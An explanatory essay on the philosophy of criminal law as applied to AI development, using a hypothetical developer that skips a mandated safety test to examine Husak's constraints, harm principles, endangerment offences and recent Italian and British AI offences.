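# When should conduct in AI development and deployment be a crime?

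## What a criminal offence adds to other kinds of regulation

When a legislature criminalises a type of conduct, courts can convict and punish people or companies for it. Legislatures have always criminalised killing and theft, and modern ones have also criminalised a great many breaches of regulation. A company that develops artificial intelligence might mislead the public about how safe a product is, train a powerful model without a legally required permit, or hide what its own tests have found. A legislature that wants to stop such conduct can leave it to lawsuits, hand it to a regulator, or make it a crime. Philosophers of law have proposed tests for when making conduct a crime is justified, though they developed most of them using older examples, especially drugs and guns. In AI policy, the debate centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which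 statutes often identify by the amount of computation used to train them.

### One broken rule, three responses

A hypothetical company, Corvane, develops a frontier model in a country that requires developers to test, before release, whether such a model can help an unskilled person carry out a serious cyberattack. Corvane skips the test to meet a launch date. Two months later a gang uses the model to lock a hospital's computers, and the hospital loses $8 million.

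The hospital decides whether to sue Corvane and whether to settle. In common-law countries, it wins if it shows that Corvane's failure more likely than not caused the loss. Damages are meant to put the hospital back where it was before the loss. The effect on Corvane is secondary, so the lawsuit achieves its purpose even if an insurer pays the whole sum and Corvane ends up no poorer.

A regulator can fine Corvane for breaking the rule without showing that the hospital suffered a loss, because the breach was complete once Corvane released the model untested. The regulator may also order the company to run the test, or suspend its licence if it has one. Typically an official makes the decision on a civil standard of proof, and the company can appeal to a court.

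A prosecution differs from both. A public prosecutor charges Corvane, and perhaps the executive who ordered the release, and can go ahead even if the hospital wants to drop the matter. Police can search, arrest and detain suspects for questioning. In exchange, the accused get more protection than defendants in other proceedings, at least on paper. They can consult a lawyer in confidence and refuse to incriminate themselves, and they must be acquitted unless the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* explains this protection largely by what follows a conviction. The executive may go to prison, and her criminal record can shut her out of certain professions, other countries, insurance and housing. Her punishment is also meant to leave her worse off, whereas damages can fully succeed without leaving Corvane worse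 off.

Even before sentencing, a conviction is also a public declaration that the conduct reflects badly on whoever did it. By contrast, a civil judgment against Corvane establishes that the company owes the hospital money, perhaps for a mistake that many competent firms might have made.

Legislatures have so far made little use of criminal offences to regulate AI specifically. The statutes that regulate AI developers rely mostly on civil and administrative penalties.

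The three responses are harder to separate than the example suggests. Courts in civil cases sometimes award exemplary damages, which are effectively a punishment. In *Six Questions About Overcriminalization* (2023), Douglas Husak, a philosopher at Rutgers University, notes that a "violation" in New York can bring up to 15 days in jail, yet the state does not count it as a crime. Husak defines criminal law as the body of law that subjects people who break it to state punishment, and punishment as the intentional imposition of a stigmatising deprivation. On that definition, a sanction can be a punishment whatever the state calls it. If the regulator fines Corvane in order to disgrace it, and not merely to recover costs or put a price on the breach, the fine is a punishment and must be justified as one. Husak adds that states have good reason to mislabel punishments, because calling a sanction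 non-punitive lets them avoid the procedural protections that an accused person could otherwise claim. Other theorists think the condemning verdict is what distinguishes criminal law, so they would not count a regulator's fine as a criminal sanction, however large it was. The disagreement matters for AI law because a legislature could write penalties big enough to ruin a company without ever using the word "crime".

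### What the prosecutor has to prove

Every offence has elements, the conditions in its definition that the prosecution must prove. Some describe conduct and circumstances, while others describe fault, the state of mind or lack of care that makes a person blameworthy. In English law, for example, taking another person's property is theft only if the taker acts dishonestly and intends to deprive the owner of it permanently.

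Fault comes in four main kinds. Suppose the offence is releasing a model that gives serious help to attackers. Corvane's executive acts with intention if she releases the model in order to give that help, and with knowledge if she is sure that it will. She is reckless if she is aware of a serious risk and takes it without justification. She is negligent if she does not notice the risk but a reasonably careful person in her job would have. A legislature has to choose which kind of fault an offence requires, and that choice can affect who is guilty more than the description of the conduct does.

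Lawyers also divide offences by what makes the conduct wrong. Some conduct, such as killing, is wrong whatever the law says (malum in se). Other conduct, such as driving on the forbidden side of the road, is wrong, if at all, only because a legal rule prohibits it (malum prohibitum). Lying to the hospital about the model's safety would be the first kind, and filing test results on day 31 when the rule allows 30 days would be the second. Most existing crimes are of the second kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and many conceivable AI offences would be too.

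### Why punishment needs a justification of its own

In *Overcriminalization* (2008), Husak imagines a state that tries to reduce obesity by making it a crime to eat doughnuts, an example Stuart Green quotes at length in his review of the book, *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?* (2009). The freedom to eat doughnuts is not very valuable, so the fact that they are unhealthy is reason enough for a tax, a ban on advertising or an education campaign. But people also have an interest in not being punished for eating one, and this is so much weightier that Husak counts it as a right. The same holds for Corvane. Nobody has a weighty interest in releasing untested models, so a modest reason may justify making developers run the test, but sending someone to prison for not running it requires a better reason.

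Two arguments support reserving criminal offences for wrongful conduct. The first is that when a court convicts people, it publicly declares that they acted wrongly, and it defames them if they did not. The second is that punishment deliberately harms people and exposes them to stigma, so it infringes a right unless they did something to forfeit it. Both arguments are weaker for a modest fine on a large company than for a prison term, so some theorists would relax the requirements for corporate offences.

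These arguments yield constraints, which are conditions that must be met before a legislature may criminalise conduct, however much good doing so would achieve. A positive reason to criminalise, by contrast, counts in favour of an offence but can be outweighed. Adam Pearce, writing in *Criminal Law and Philosophy*, describes the requirement of wrongness as a negative principle, one that gives no reason to criminalise anything and only rules out criminalising what is not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of gun possession. If possessing a gun is not wrong, and if wrongfulness is a true constraint, the legislature may not make possession a crime, even if a ban would save many lives that nothing else could save.

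Victor Tadros, Antony Duff and others doubt that any constraint of this form can be justified. They would have legislators weigh everything relevant about each proposed offence, without ruling any out in advance. Defenders of constraints can reply without appealing to rights. Speed limits forbid some safe driving, but they are worth having because drivers misjudge what is safe. Legislators similarly underrate the harm that punishment does to people whose lives are unlike their own, and they may do better under a rule that occasionally blocks a good law than without one. Whether such a rule is worth having depends on how often legislators would err without it, which nobody has measured.

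### Husak's seven constraints

The best-known list of constraints is the one in Husak's book. He argues that American criminal law covers far too much, and offers seven conditions that a new offence should have to meet. Four of them he calls internal, because he thinks that existing criminal law is already committed to them:

1. Non-trivial harm or evil: the legislature must design the offence to prohibit a harm or evil that is more than trivial.
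2. Wrongfulness: the conduct must be in some sense wrong (how far the law itself may make it so is a dispute of its own).
3. Desert: the state may punish people only if they deserve it, and only as much as they deserve.
4. Burden of proof: whoever wants the offence must make the case for it.

The other three are external. They rest on a political theory of what could override a person's right not to be punished, and Husak models them on a test that American courts use to review certain laws under the constitution:

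5. Substantial state interest: the offence must serve an aim that is legitimate for a state and important.
6. Direct advancement: there must be evidence that the offence will in fact serve that aim.
7. Minimum necessary extent: the offence must reach no further than the aim requires, and no equally effective but less extensive alternative may exist.

Husak derives the internal constraints from defences that criminal law already recognises. The law lets off people who broke a rule to avoid a greater evil, or whose breach was too slight to matter. These defences make sense, he argues, only if each offence aims to prevent some real harm or evil. Likewise, a court can excuse an insane defendant only if the conduct was wrong.

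Reviewers admired the book but doubted this step. Green objects that Husak is trying to derive an "ought" from an "is". The fact that current law presupposes a harm requirement does not show that the requirement is right, and if legislatures have created as many bad offences as Husak believes, there is little reason to trust the general doctrines that developed alongside them. Husak concedes a "tension" here. Green accepts most of the constraints but would base them on principles of justice outside the law. He also thinks parts of the list overlap. Desert, on his reading, mostly repeats harm and wrongfulness, and it confuses the legislature's question about a type of conduct with a court's question about one defendant. He thinks the list also fails to account for the burdens of criminalisation. An offence could meet all seven conditions and still do more damage than good, once one counts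 investigations, trials, prisons and the effects on prisoners' families.

The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner was harsher in his review of *Overcriminalization*. He agrees that criminal law contains the first three constraints, but argues that they would not restrain a zealous legislator. Every legislator who proposes an offence believes that it targets some real harm, so a constraint on purpose excludes almost nothing. If breaking a law is wrong when the law is morally acceptable, the wrongfulness constraint cannot help to determine whether the law is acceptable. The desert constraint is circular in the same way, since people deserve punishment for breaking a law only if the law was already justified. Gardner denies that criminal law contains the burden-of-proof constraint at all, because a state that failed to prohibit murder could not excuse itself by saying that its critics had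 yet to make their case. He concludes that the internal constraints are either part of existing law and very weak, or strong and in need of an independent defence.

Gardner thinks more highly of Husak's external constraints, because they require a legislature to ask whether its law will work. But he finds a gap in them too, because Husak seems to allow that a state may have a substantial interest in merely expressing disapproval. An offence created to send a message advances that interest as soon as it becomes law. A law against releasing untested models could then meet the requirement that it directly advance the state's interest, even if it prevented no attacks. Gardner would close the gap by requiring the message itself to prevent harm, in proportion to the harm the law does.

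A different worry is that Husak's constraints may lend respectability to the laws they were meant to stop. *Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship*, an article on British terrorism and money-laundering offences, argues that these offences are compatible with the constraints if understood as protecting potential victims from feeling vulnerable. The same risk arises with AI, because lawmakers can describe almost any proposed offence as protecting the public from a catastrophe. Darryl Brown (2010) observes in *Can Criminal Law Be Controlled?* that Husak addresses his constraints to legislatures, which created most of the excess criminal law and are poor at acting on principles that the majority dislikes. Brown still thinks Husak is probably right to address them, because legislatures have a long record of repealing offences as opinion changes, and courts have mostly followed them.

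Husak's 2023 article moves towards the critics in some ways, though it does not answer Gardner point by point. Husak examines three limiting principles, wrongfulness, harm and the seriousness of the offence, and reports large difficulties with each. He lists five grounds for doubting the harm principle. He still regards wrongfulness as the most compelling of the three and thinks it would be absurd to give it up, but he admits that it does little to limit new offences without an agreed theory of what is wrong. He also notes that many critics of excessive criminal law call for more prosecutions when the defendant is a corporation.

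Gardner seems right to object that the internal constraints cannot by themselves sort good AI offences from bad ones. A legislature can still use them to identify the claims it has to defend. A minister who proposes to imprison Corvane's executive would have to say what harm the offence targets, what the executive did wrong and what evidence there is that prison would help, and others could see if any of these answers was weak.

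### Two rival starting points

Legal moralists hold that the wrongness of conduct is itself a reason to criminalise it. In Michael Moore's retributive version, people who culpably do wrong deserve to suffer, their suffering the punishment they deserve is good in itself, and criminal law exists to bring it about. Legal moralism need not make every wrong a crime. Duff, a more modest moralist, confines criminal law to wrongs that concern the public. *The Limits of Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that the English judge Patrick Devlin thought lawmakers must balance the case against an immoral practice with other values, so immorality alone will often not justify a law against it. For a moralist, the central fact about Corvane is that someone put strangers in danger to meet a launch date, which is a reason to punish that person even if doing so would not deter other companies.

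Consequentialists deny this. For them only effects count, so punishment, which is itself a harm, must prevent more harm than it causes. The economic version of this view starts from the fact that wrongdoers often escape. Suppose that victims can trace one attack in four to the company that skipped its tests, and that each attack costs 8 million dollars. A company that pays full damages when caught then pays an average of 2 million per attack, so skipping the tests may be profitable. To raise the average to 8 million, the company would have to pay 32 million each time it is caught. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed called the amount above damages a "kicker", and on the economic account punishment serves as one. This argument supports a penalty above damages but does not yet show that the conduct should be a crime, since a regulator could collect the 32 million. Prison becomes relevant when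 the company cannot pay, or when the executive who made the decision will have left before the penalty is due.

Husak's main complaint against the economists is that they cannot explain blame. Criminal law everywhere punishes murder more severely than manslaughter because the murderer is more culpable, and there is no reason to think that murder always needs more deterrence. Green finds the complaint powerful but would keep the idea of the kicker as one element in a theory that also includes desert. Many theorists hold similar mixed views, in which the law should first try to prevent wrongs and, where it fails, call the wrongdoer to account. Strict consequentialists and moralists disagree in hard cases. For example, if convicting a blameless executive would frighten the whole industry into testing its models, only the consequentialist would have a reason to convict.

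## Non-trivial harm and the risk of harm

Nobody was worse off on the day Corvane released its model untested. The hospital lost its $8 million two months later, and only because a gang decided to attack it. If the model had been useless to attackers, the same failure to test it would have harmed nobody. Much of the conduct that legislators want to stop in AI development makes harm more likely, but whether the harm happens depends on luck or on other people. Husak's first constraint, that an offence must aim at a non-trivial harm or evil, therefore raises two problems for AI law: what counts as harm, and how far a legislature may go in punishing people who have only risked it.

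### What counts as harm

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society may exercise power over its members against their will only "to prevent harm to others". He meant every kind of compulsion, including the pressure of public opinion. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg applied a looser version of the idea to criminal law in *Harm to Others* (1984). He held that preventing harm is always a good reason to create a crime, but that sparing people serious affront or disgust can also be a good reason.

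Feinberg also defined harm in a way that many later writers start from. One person harms another by setting back the other's interests and wronging them in doing so. Husak's 1995 article, *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, explains why the definition needs both conditions. If Corvane builds a better product and a rival loses half its customers, the rival's interests suffer, but Corvane has not harmed it in Feinberg's sense because Corvane competed fairly and wronged nobody. An executive who lies to an inspector who already knows the truth may do wrong, but she causes no harm in this sense because she sets back nobody's interests.

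It also excludes distress, offence and irritation, unless they lead to something worse. In *Harm Principles*, the legal philosopher James Edwards traces a narrower view to Joseph Raz, on which people suffer harm only when their prospects in life get worse because they have lost opportunities or the ability to use them. Being frisked at an airport, waiting in a queue or getting a rude answer from a chatbot is usually harmless in this sense, but a week without patient records seriously harms a hospital and its patients. The word "non-trivial" then excludes harms that are real but slight. Some codes give courts a similar power over individual cases. The Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, requires judges to dismiss a prosecution if the defendant did not cause or threaten the harm the offence is meant to prevent. A developer who files test results on day 31 would have a good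 case for dismissal.

It is harder to say what the victim's position should be compared with. Edwards imagines a doctor who maliciously prolongs a patient's fever, when a second doctor would otherwise have poisoned her. The patient is no worse off than she would otherwise have been, but she is much worse off than she was entitled to be. A developer could defend itself with the first comparison by arguing that a competitor would have released an equally dangerous model within weeks. That defence is unattractive because two racing companies could both use it, and then neither would have harmed anyone. It fails if the baseline is what people are entitled to, but a court would then need to know what the hospital was entitled to expect from Corvane.

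### Harmful acts and laws that prevent harm

Mill's famous sentence is about the purpose of using power, but in the same paragraph he adds that the conduct itself must be likely to do evil to someone else. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, point out that these are different claims, and that Feinberg and many others shift between them. Under what they call the Harmful Conduct Principle, there is good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if it harms others. Under the Harm Prevention Principle, there is good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm to others.

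Whether conduct is harmful doesn't settle whether banning it would prevent harm. English law makes it a crime to touch people in unusual ways without their consent, and much of this touching does no harm. If the harmless kind were legal, more people would try it, and some would misjudge the situation or start a fight. A ban on all of it may therefore prevent harm that a narrower ban would not. A ban on harmful conduct, meanwhile, may do no good, or may shift the conduct to less scrupulous people who make it worse. If a ban on publishing a certain kind of model led only careful developers to stop, it could satisfy the Harmful Conduct Principle while increasing the total harm.

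Edwards applies the prevention principle by comparing two imaginary worlds that differ only in their law. His example is a man who enters a stranger's house, naps in the bed and leaves without a trace. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein had used such a case to argue that harm principles fail, since the intrusion is harmless but is plainly something the law may criminalize. Edwards replies that we should compare a world where the law bans all trespass with one where it bans only harmful trespass. In the second world, more people would enter houses they believed to be empty, and some of those houses would be occupied.

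The same comparison works for Corvane. One country punishes every developer that releases an untested frontier model, and another punishes only those whose untested models turn out to be dangerous. In the second country, executives who feel sure their models are safe will skip the test, and some will be wrong. If the first country suffers fewer attacks as a result, its law passes the prevention test, even though it also convicts developers whose models were harmless.

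Edwards sketches an argument for each principle. If the state has no right to coerce people unless their conduct gives someone else a grievance, and only harm or the risk of it gives a grievance, then conduct must itself be harmful or risky to be made a crime. The argument for requiring prevention starts from the damage that criminal law does, not only to prisoners and their families but also to cautious people who give up lawful activities too close to the banned one. A researcher who tests how models can be misused might drop that work if a badly worded offence seemed to cover it. Legislators cannot control who will suffer in these ways, so on this argument only a reduction in harm can justify the damage. Edwards does not try to prove the main premise of either argument. Duff and Marshall see no need to choose between the principles, because on their view each supplies a reason for an offence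 and neither has to be a limit.

Husak's constraint belongs to a third family because it concerns what an offence is designed to do. Gardner complained that every legislator believes in the purpose of their own bill. The prevention principle is harder to satisfy because it requires evidence about results. Showing that powerful models can do harm does not establish that a particular offence would reduce it. An offence may also be justified even if a company that committed it shows that its model harmed nobody.

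### Harcourt's objection

Critics have long complained that it is too easy to show that a law prevents harm. Even a ban on picking daisies would prevent some back injuries and allergic reactions. Bernard Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, applied this complaint to American politics. People who wanted laws against prostitution, pornography or drugs had once argued from morality, but by the 1990s they argued from harm. The "broken windows" theory of policing, which holds that small signs of disorder invite serious crime, let them describe almost any nuisance as a cause of robbery and assault. Opponents of these laws pointed to the harms of enforcing them. Harcourt argued that once both sides could point to harm, the harm principle no longer settled these disputes, and people had to compare the kinds and amounts of harm on each side.

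People make competing claims about harm in AI policy too. Job losses, false news, emotional dependence on chatbots and falling behind a foreign rival are all described as harms, and the last is an argument against regulation. Edwards replies to the daisy example that a full statement of the prevention principle must also compare the offence with other ways of preventing the harm, and with doing nothing. A ban on picking daisies then fails, since the prosecutions would be far worse than the allergies. The reply works, but it concedes a good deal to Harcourt, because the comparison, not the harm requirement, now rules out the ban. Feinberg's requirement that a setback to someone's interests also be a wrong does more to limit which harms count. People who lose their jobs because a cheaper tool does the work have usually suffered a real loss, but nobody has wronged them.

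### Danger in the case at hand and danger as a type

No serious theorist confines criminal law to acts that cause harm, because attempted murder would then be legal. Feinberg therefore sometimes writes that criminal conduct must harm others or unreasonably risk harming them. Husak thinks adding risk is necessary but endangers the whole effort to limit the criminal law. For example, the harm principle seemed to exclude a law against dropping out of school, but such a law might then be justified because teenagers who leave school early are arguably more likely to commit crimes later.

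German criminal lawyers distinguish two kinds of risk offence. Concrete endangerment requires that the accused put someone in danger. Abstract endangerment requires only conduct of a dangerous type, so it is no defence to show that nobody was at risk on the day. Duff and Marshall illustrate the difference with a driver who takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. He endangers someone if another car is coming and the two just miss each other, but if the road is empty he has only taken the risk of doing so. Under the German code, driving while unfit through drink carries up to one year in prison, or up to five years if the driver thereby endangers another person's life or limb, or valuable property.

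Many countries also punish anyone who drives with more than a fixed amount of alcohol in the blood. Most people over the limit are dangerous, or at least cannot know that they are safe. But Duff and Marshall imagine a driver who has taken tests and knows that this amount does not impair her. Lawyers would usually classify her case as abstract endangerment too, which they think is misleading because she endangers nobody and takes no unreasonable risk. If a legislature may punish her at all, it must be because a fixed limit prevents accidents that a vaguer rule would not.

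A legislature could write Corvane's offence to punish releasing a model that puts people in danger, releasing one without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it is dangerous, or releasing, before filing test results, any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The broader the offence, the easier it is to prove and to understand in advance. A court can apply a rule based on computation by reading a log, but for an offence of concrete endangerment it must decide what a model could have done in the hands of people who may never have used it. However, the simple rule also catches a careful developer who knows from her own, better tests that the model is safe.

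Article 24 of Law 132/2025, Italy's general AI law, gave the government twelve months from October 2025 to write new offences. Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026) reports that these had to cover intentional or negligent failures to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems, but only failures that caused a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state.

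The government issued Legislative Decree 160/2026 just before its deadline. The decree came into force on 30 September 2026 and added Article 437-bis to the criminal code. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the article covers people who design, train, produce or market "high-risk" AI systems. If they intentionally omit required technical safeguards or human oversight, they face one to five years in prison where this endangers life or safety, and two to eight where it endangers the state. Gross negligence carries a lower sentence. Businesses that only use such systems are liable only if they intentionally omit human oversight, a limit that was missing from the draft of June 2026. Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) gives the example of a system that controls traffic lights, where the crime doesn't require a crash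 but the missing safeguard must have led to danger.

The mandate called for "concrete" danger, while published accounts of the final article mention only "danger". Since the danger must result from the omission, "concrete" danger still seems the natural reading, and it makes the offence much harder to prove than a breach of the rules alone. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI*, which discusses the draft, compares the offence to an existing workplace safety offence and predicts that judges will ask whether the missing measures would have prevented typical malfunctions. The offence might not apply to Corvane at all. The "high-risk" category comes from the European Union's AI Act, which, as Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia* (2026) notes, classifies systems by their purpose and field of use. A general-purpose model is not "high-risk" merely because it is powerful.

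Carlo Nordio, the justice minister, defended the offence by arguing that criminal law cannot apply retroactively. In Key4biz's *Deepfake, sanzioni per le aziende*, he warns that new technology lets offenders do things that no existing crime covers, so legislators have to look ahead. This is a fair reason for not waiting until someone has died, but it applies to every new technology, so it doesn't establish which risks should be criminalised.

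Some risks plainly do not justify criminal punishment. Building bridges, practising medicine and driving all expose other people to substantial danger, but almost nobody wants to ban them. Lawyers in Germany and other civil-law countries handle such risks through the doctrine of permissible risk. Suppose a driver obeys every traffic rule and kills a child who runs into the road. He has caused the death, but under this doctrine it is not his crime, because he created only the danger that any driver is allowed to create. If he was speeding, and the child died because he could not stop in time, the death can be attributed to him.

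The doctrine is easiest to apply where detailed rules already exist, as they do for traffic. For frontier models, people agree much less on how much danger a developer may create, and a court would have to decide this with a victim already in front of it. If the law required a particular test, developers would know where permissible risk ends, and a company that ran the test honestly and passed would have a strong defence even if an attack followed.

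### Four conditions for punishing risk

Husak has tried to say when an offence that people can commit without harming anyone is justified. In *Overcriminalization* he sets four conditions:

1. Substantial risk: the conduct must create a substantial risk of harm.
2. Prevention: the offence must actually make that harm less likely.
3. Ultimate harm: the legislature must be entitled to criminalise the harm itself when somebody causes it on purpose.
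4. Culpability: the accused must be to blame with regard to that ultimate harm, and not only for doing the forbidden act.

The 1995 article addresses some of the same issues with five principles, two of which have no counterpart among the four. One requires the act to be close enough to the harm, so ordering a mask for a robbery is not yet a crime. The other, offered more tentatively, is that people who voluntarily abandon their plan should escape liability.

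The third condition rests on the argument that risking a bad result cannot be worse than causing it deliberately, so if the deliberate act should be legal, the risky one should be too. Businesses may legally buy software to cut staff, so under Husak's principle a legislature may not punish a company for the risk that a model it trains will put people out of work.

The condition is difficult to apply when the wording of an offence does not name the harm it is meant to prevent. Husak's example is a ban on selling pornographic films. If the aim is to prevent sexual assaults, the ultimate harm is clearly criminal. If the aim is to stop viewers from adopting a sexist ideology, the ban fails the condition, unless spreading that ideology on purpose should also be a crime. A ban on training models above a certain size would raise the same difficulty. It would satisfy the condition if it were meant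 to prevent cyberattacks, but probably not if it were meant to stop chatbots from changing people's political opinions. Legislators who propose such a ban should therefore have to name the harm they want to prevent.

Culpability is the most demanding condition. Lighting a match is attempted arson only if the person means to start a fire. For crimes of this kind, American law often requires that the accused intend the final harm. Husak leaves open whether knowledge or recklessness might sometimes be enough, and he admits that applying the principle consistently would rule out many existing offences, including drink-driving laws under which people are convicted despite taking reasonable care. If AI offences required intention, they would apply to almost no developers, since even a careless company does not want its customers to attack hospitals. Recklessness is a better standard, because a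 company that knows its product may help attackers, and releases it anyway to meet a launch date, is to blame for the danger even if it hopes that no attack will happen.

With these conditions, Husak also departs somewhat from Feinberg, who holds that criminal prohibitions are legitimate only when they protect rights. Husak doubts that anyone has a right that a stranger not own burglar's tools, or that anyone could say whose right it would be. He concludes that the state may punish some conduct that violates no right, because the conduct makes later violations more likely. That conclusion suits AI offences, because the eventual victims are usually unknown when the company acts.

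### A probable death or an improbable catastrophe

Husak's first condition can mean two things. A risk may be substantial because the harm is likely, or because the harm is so large that even a small chance of it matters. Suppose one company's product has a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person, and another's has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths, which is the chance multiplied by the number of people killed, is 0.1 for the first product and 100 for the second.

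| | Chance of the harm | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Catastrophic product | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

If a legislature punished only risks with a probability above 1 in 100, it would punish the maker of the ordinary product but not the maker of the catastrophic one, even though the catastrophic product carries a thousand times as many expected deaths. Punishing only risks of more than one expected death would reverse the result.

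The case for counting expected deaths is that a legislature makes rules for a type of conduct, which many companies may repeat. A thousand launches of the ordinary product would be expected to cause 100 deaths, and a thousand launches of the catastrophic one 100,000. Yet there would be about a 90 per cent chance that the thousand catastrophic launches killed nobody (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). An industry could therefore have an excellent safety record while doing something terrible that a rule based only on probability would not cover.

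One argument for a probability threshold is that larger risks are easier to prove. A jury can check whether a company saw its product fail in ten of a hundred trials. But a figure of 1 in 10,000 for an event that has never happened has to come from a model or expert judgement. Experts could easily disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, and at the lower figure the expected deaths would fall to 0.1, the same as for the ordinary product. The estimates are likely to be worst where the stakes are highest, as with human extinction. Harcourt's worry also applies, because without a threshold anyone can make any conduct look criminal by imagining a large enough disaster and multiplying its harm by a tiny probability. Finally, a threshold gives more weight to the risk each individual faces. If the ordinary risk falls on one known person, she has the strongest grievance,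 on the view that coercion requires one, because she faces a 1 in 10 chance of death while each of the million faces 1 in 10,000.

Edwards writes that even a tiny risk is unjustifiable if there is little or no reason for the act and the possible harm is great. This suggests a way between the two rules, in which it matters how burdensome a precaution would have been. If a two-day test would have ruled out most of the danger, Corvane had only a trivial reason for not running it, and a court can see this without knowing whether the danger was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Expected harm is then a good guide for a legislature deciding which precautions to require, because it can take evidence from many experts and revise the rule later. It is a bad standard for a jury, which should be asked something it can answer, such as whether the company knew of the precaution and skipped it. The drawback of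 this division is that the law would rely more on offences of abstract endangerment, which risk convicting people whose conduct was safe.

### Harm through other people's choices

Corvane can also point out that the gang that attacked the hospital acted freely. Criminal lawyers call a harm remote when it depends on what other people later choose to do. In Duff and Marshall's example, someone leaves a gun and ammunition in a parked car, and a thief may take them and shoot somebody. On one view, the owner shares responsibility for the shooting only if he was a party to it, for instance because he left the gun there to help the thief. On another, everyone has a civic duty to consider how their conduct might make it easier for others to commit crimes.

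Duff and Marshall find the second view plausible but see a difficulty in basing an offence on it. People disagree widely about how much care the duty requires, and a law that only prohibited making crime too easy would give little guidance. A sensible legislature therefore writes detailed rules on who may own a gun and how to store it. Similar reasoning supports requiring AI developers to test for dangerous capabilities and protect their models from theft. Such rules are clear, but like the alcohol limit, they will also cover some people who endanger nobody.

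Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner object to punishing one person to prevent harm that others might do, because this treats the person as a mere means. Edwards answers that the objection depends on what else the legislature requires. If it punishes people only when they have acted wrongly and deserve punishment, it respects their claims, and also requiring that the offence prevent harm gives them more protection. A legislature can rely on this answer only if skipping a test was itself wrong, and the gang's later conduct could not make it wrong.

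Harm can also depend on others when many small contributions add up. A town's rubbish in a river can make people ill even though no single household's rubbish makes a difference. Enough machine-written reviews could similarly make all reviews worthless. Feinberg thought the best answer to pollution was a licensing agency, which can decide how much each person may contribute.

Remoteness from harm is less of an obstacle to criminalisation when a product has one obvious use. In 2025 the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included an offence aimed at AI tools for producing sexual images of children. As introduced, the offence covered anyone who made, adapted, possessed or supplied a program made or adapted for creating such images, and carried a maximum sentence of five years. The tool harms no child until someone uses it, but the ultimate harm is undoubtedly criminal,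 and a person who builds a program for that purpose has joined in what its users will do. Banning the tool also loses almost nothing, since a program made for this purpose has no legitimate use.

The maker of a general-purpose image model is in a different position, even if the model can be used for the same abuse. Most of its users want things like logos and holiday cards, and the maker does not intend the abuse. Husak discusses a gun dealer who sells for profit while knowing that a buyer will commit a crime, or ignoring the risk. He thinks the sale might be permissible, though he grants ample room for doubt. A ban on making the model would be like a ban on selling guns to anyone, and would destroy far more of value. An offence of omitting a known and cheap safeguard would be easier to defend, because the developer could comply and keep its lawful business.

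The wording "made or adapted" distinguishes between some people who work with the same model. Someone who retrains a freely available general model on abuse images has adapted it, while the original developer has not. The case is harder when a developer learns that customers regularly produce such images with its service, could easily block most of the images, and changes nothing. An offence limited to tools made or adapted for abuse would not cover this developer, because it did not make its tool for that purpose, even though it knows more about the harm than the gun dealer knows about any single buyer.

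## Wrongfulness, and whether the law may create the wrong

Under Husak's second constraint, the wrongfulness test, a legislature may criminalise conduct only if it is morally wrong. Some conduct passes easily. If a developer knows customers are making abuse images with its service and could easily block most of them, doing nothing is wrong regardless of the law. But if a developer files its test results on day 31, that is wrong, if at all, only because a rule set the limit at 30. Whether late filing can pass the test depends on how far the law itself may create the wrong, and philosophers who accept the test disagree about that.

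The answer matters in AI policy because legislators often want to forbid conduct that was ordinary before anyone proposed a rule, such as training a large model without a permit. *Conceptual Utility of Malum Prohibitum* (2015) gives two older examples of the same problem, fishing without a licence and buying drugs without a prescription. These offences have long troubled people who think the state should punish only blameworthy conduct.

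### Why require a wrong at all

Convicting people who did nothing wrong defames them, so a legislature has to be truthful about what it calls a crime. Duff argues in *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism* that the legislature must be honest, criminalising only what it believes to be wrong, and that its belief must also be correct. A parliament that made unlicensed training a crime only to look tough would fail the first requirement, even if such training were wrong. A parliament that sincerely believed such training was wrong would fail the second if it were mistaken.

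Pearce (2020), in *Evaluating Wrongness Constraints on Criminalisation*, separates the argument that false convictions defame people from the argument that punishing innocent people is unjust. A state could impose hardship on offenders without condemning them, and it would still have to justify the hardship. He also notes that the argument about punishment is limited, because criminalising conduct exposes people to punishment but does not guarantee it. If a state kept property offences on its books but stopped punishing them, the injustice of punishing innocent people would no longer be a reason to confine those offences to wrongs, though false convictions would still defame people.

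Another argument is based on liberty. On one version, freedom to do wrong has no value, so a law that forbids only wrongs takes away nothing valuable. On a more cautious version, every prohibition is a loss of liberty that only the wrongness of the conduct can outweigh. On either version, an engineer can complain if the law forbids a harmless experiment, but not if it forbids her to lie to an inspector.

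Some theorists have a further reason to accept the test. Duff, for example, believes that the only good reason to make conduct a crime is that it deserves condemnation. If he is right, a legislature has no reason to criminalise conduct that is not wrong.

### Three forms of the test

Pearce distinguishes three versions, which differ in what must already be true before the legislature acts:

- **Strong:** the conduct must be wrong independently of all law.
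- **Moderate:** the conduct must be wrong independently of criminal law. Breaking a justified regulation can count as a wrong.
- **Weak:** the conduct must be wrong, but making it a crime may be part of what makes it wrong.

Duff defends the moderate form but calls it "strong", following the philosopher Victor Tadros, who distinguished only two forms.

| Conduct | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
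| Lying to a hospital about a model's safety | passes | passes | passes |
| Breaking a justified filing deadline | fails | passes | passes |
| Conduct that becomes wrong only when a criminal ban changes how others behave | fails | fails | passes |
| Harmless conduct under a pointless ban | fails | fails | fails |

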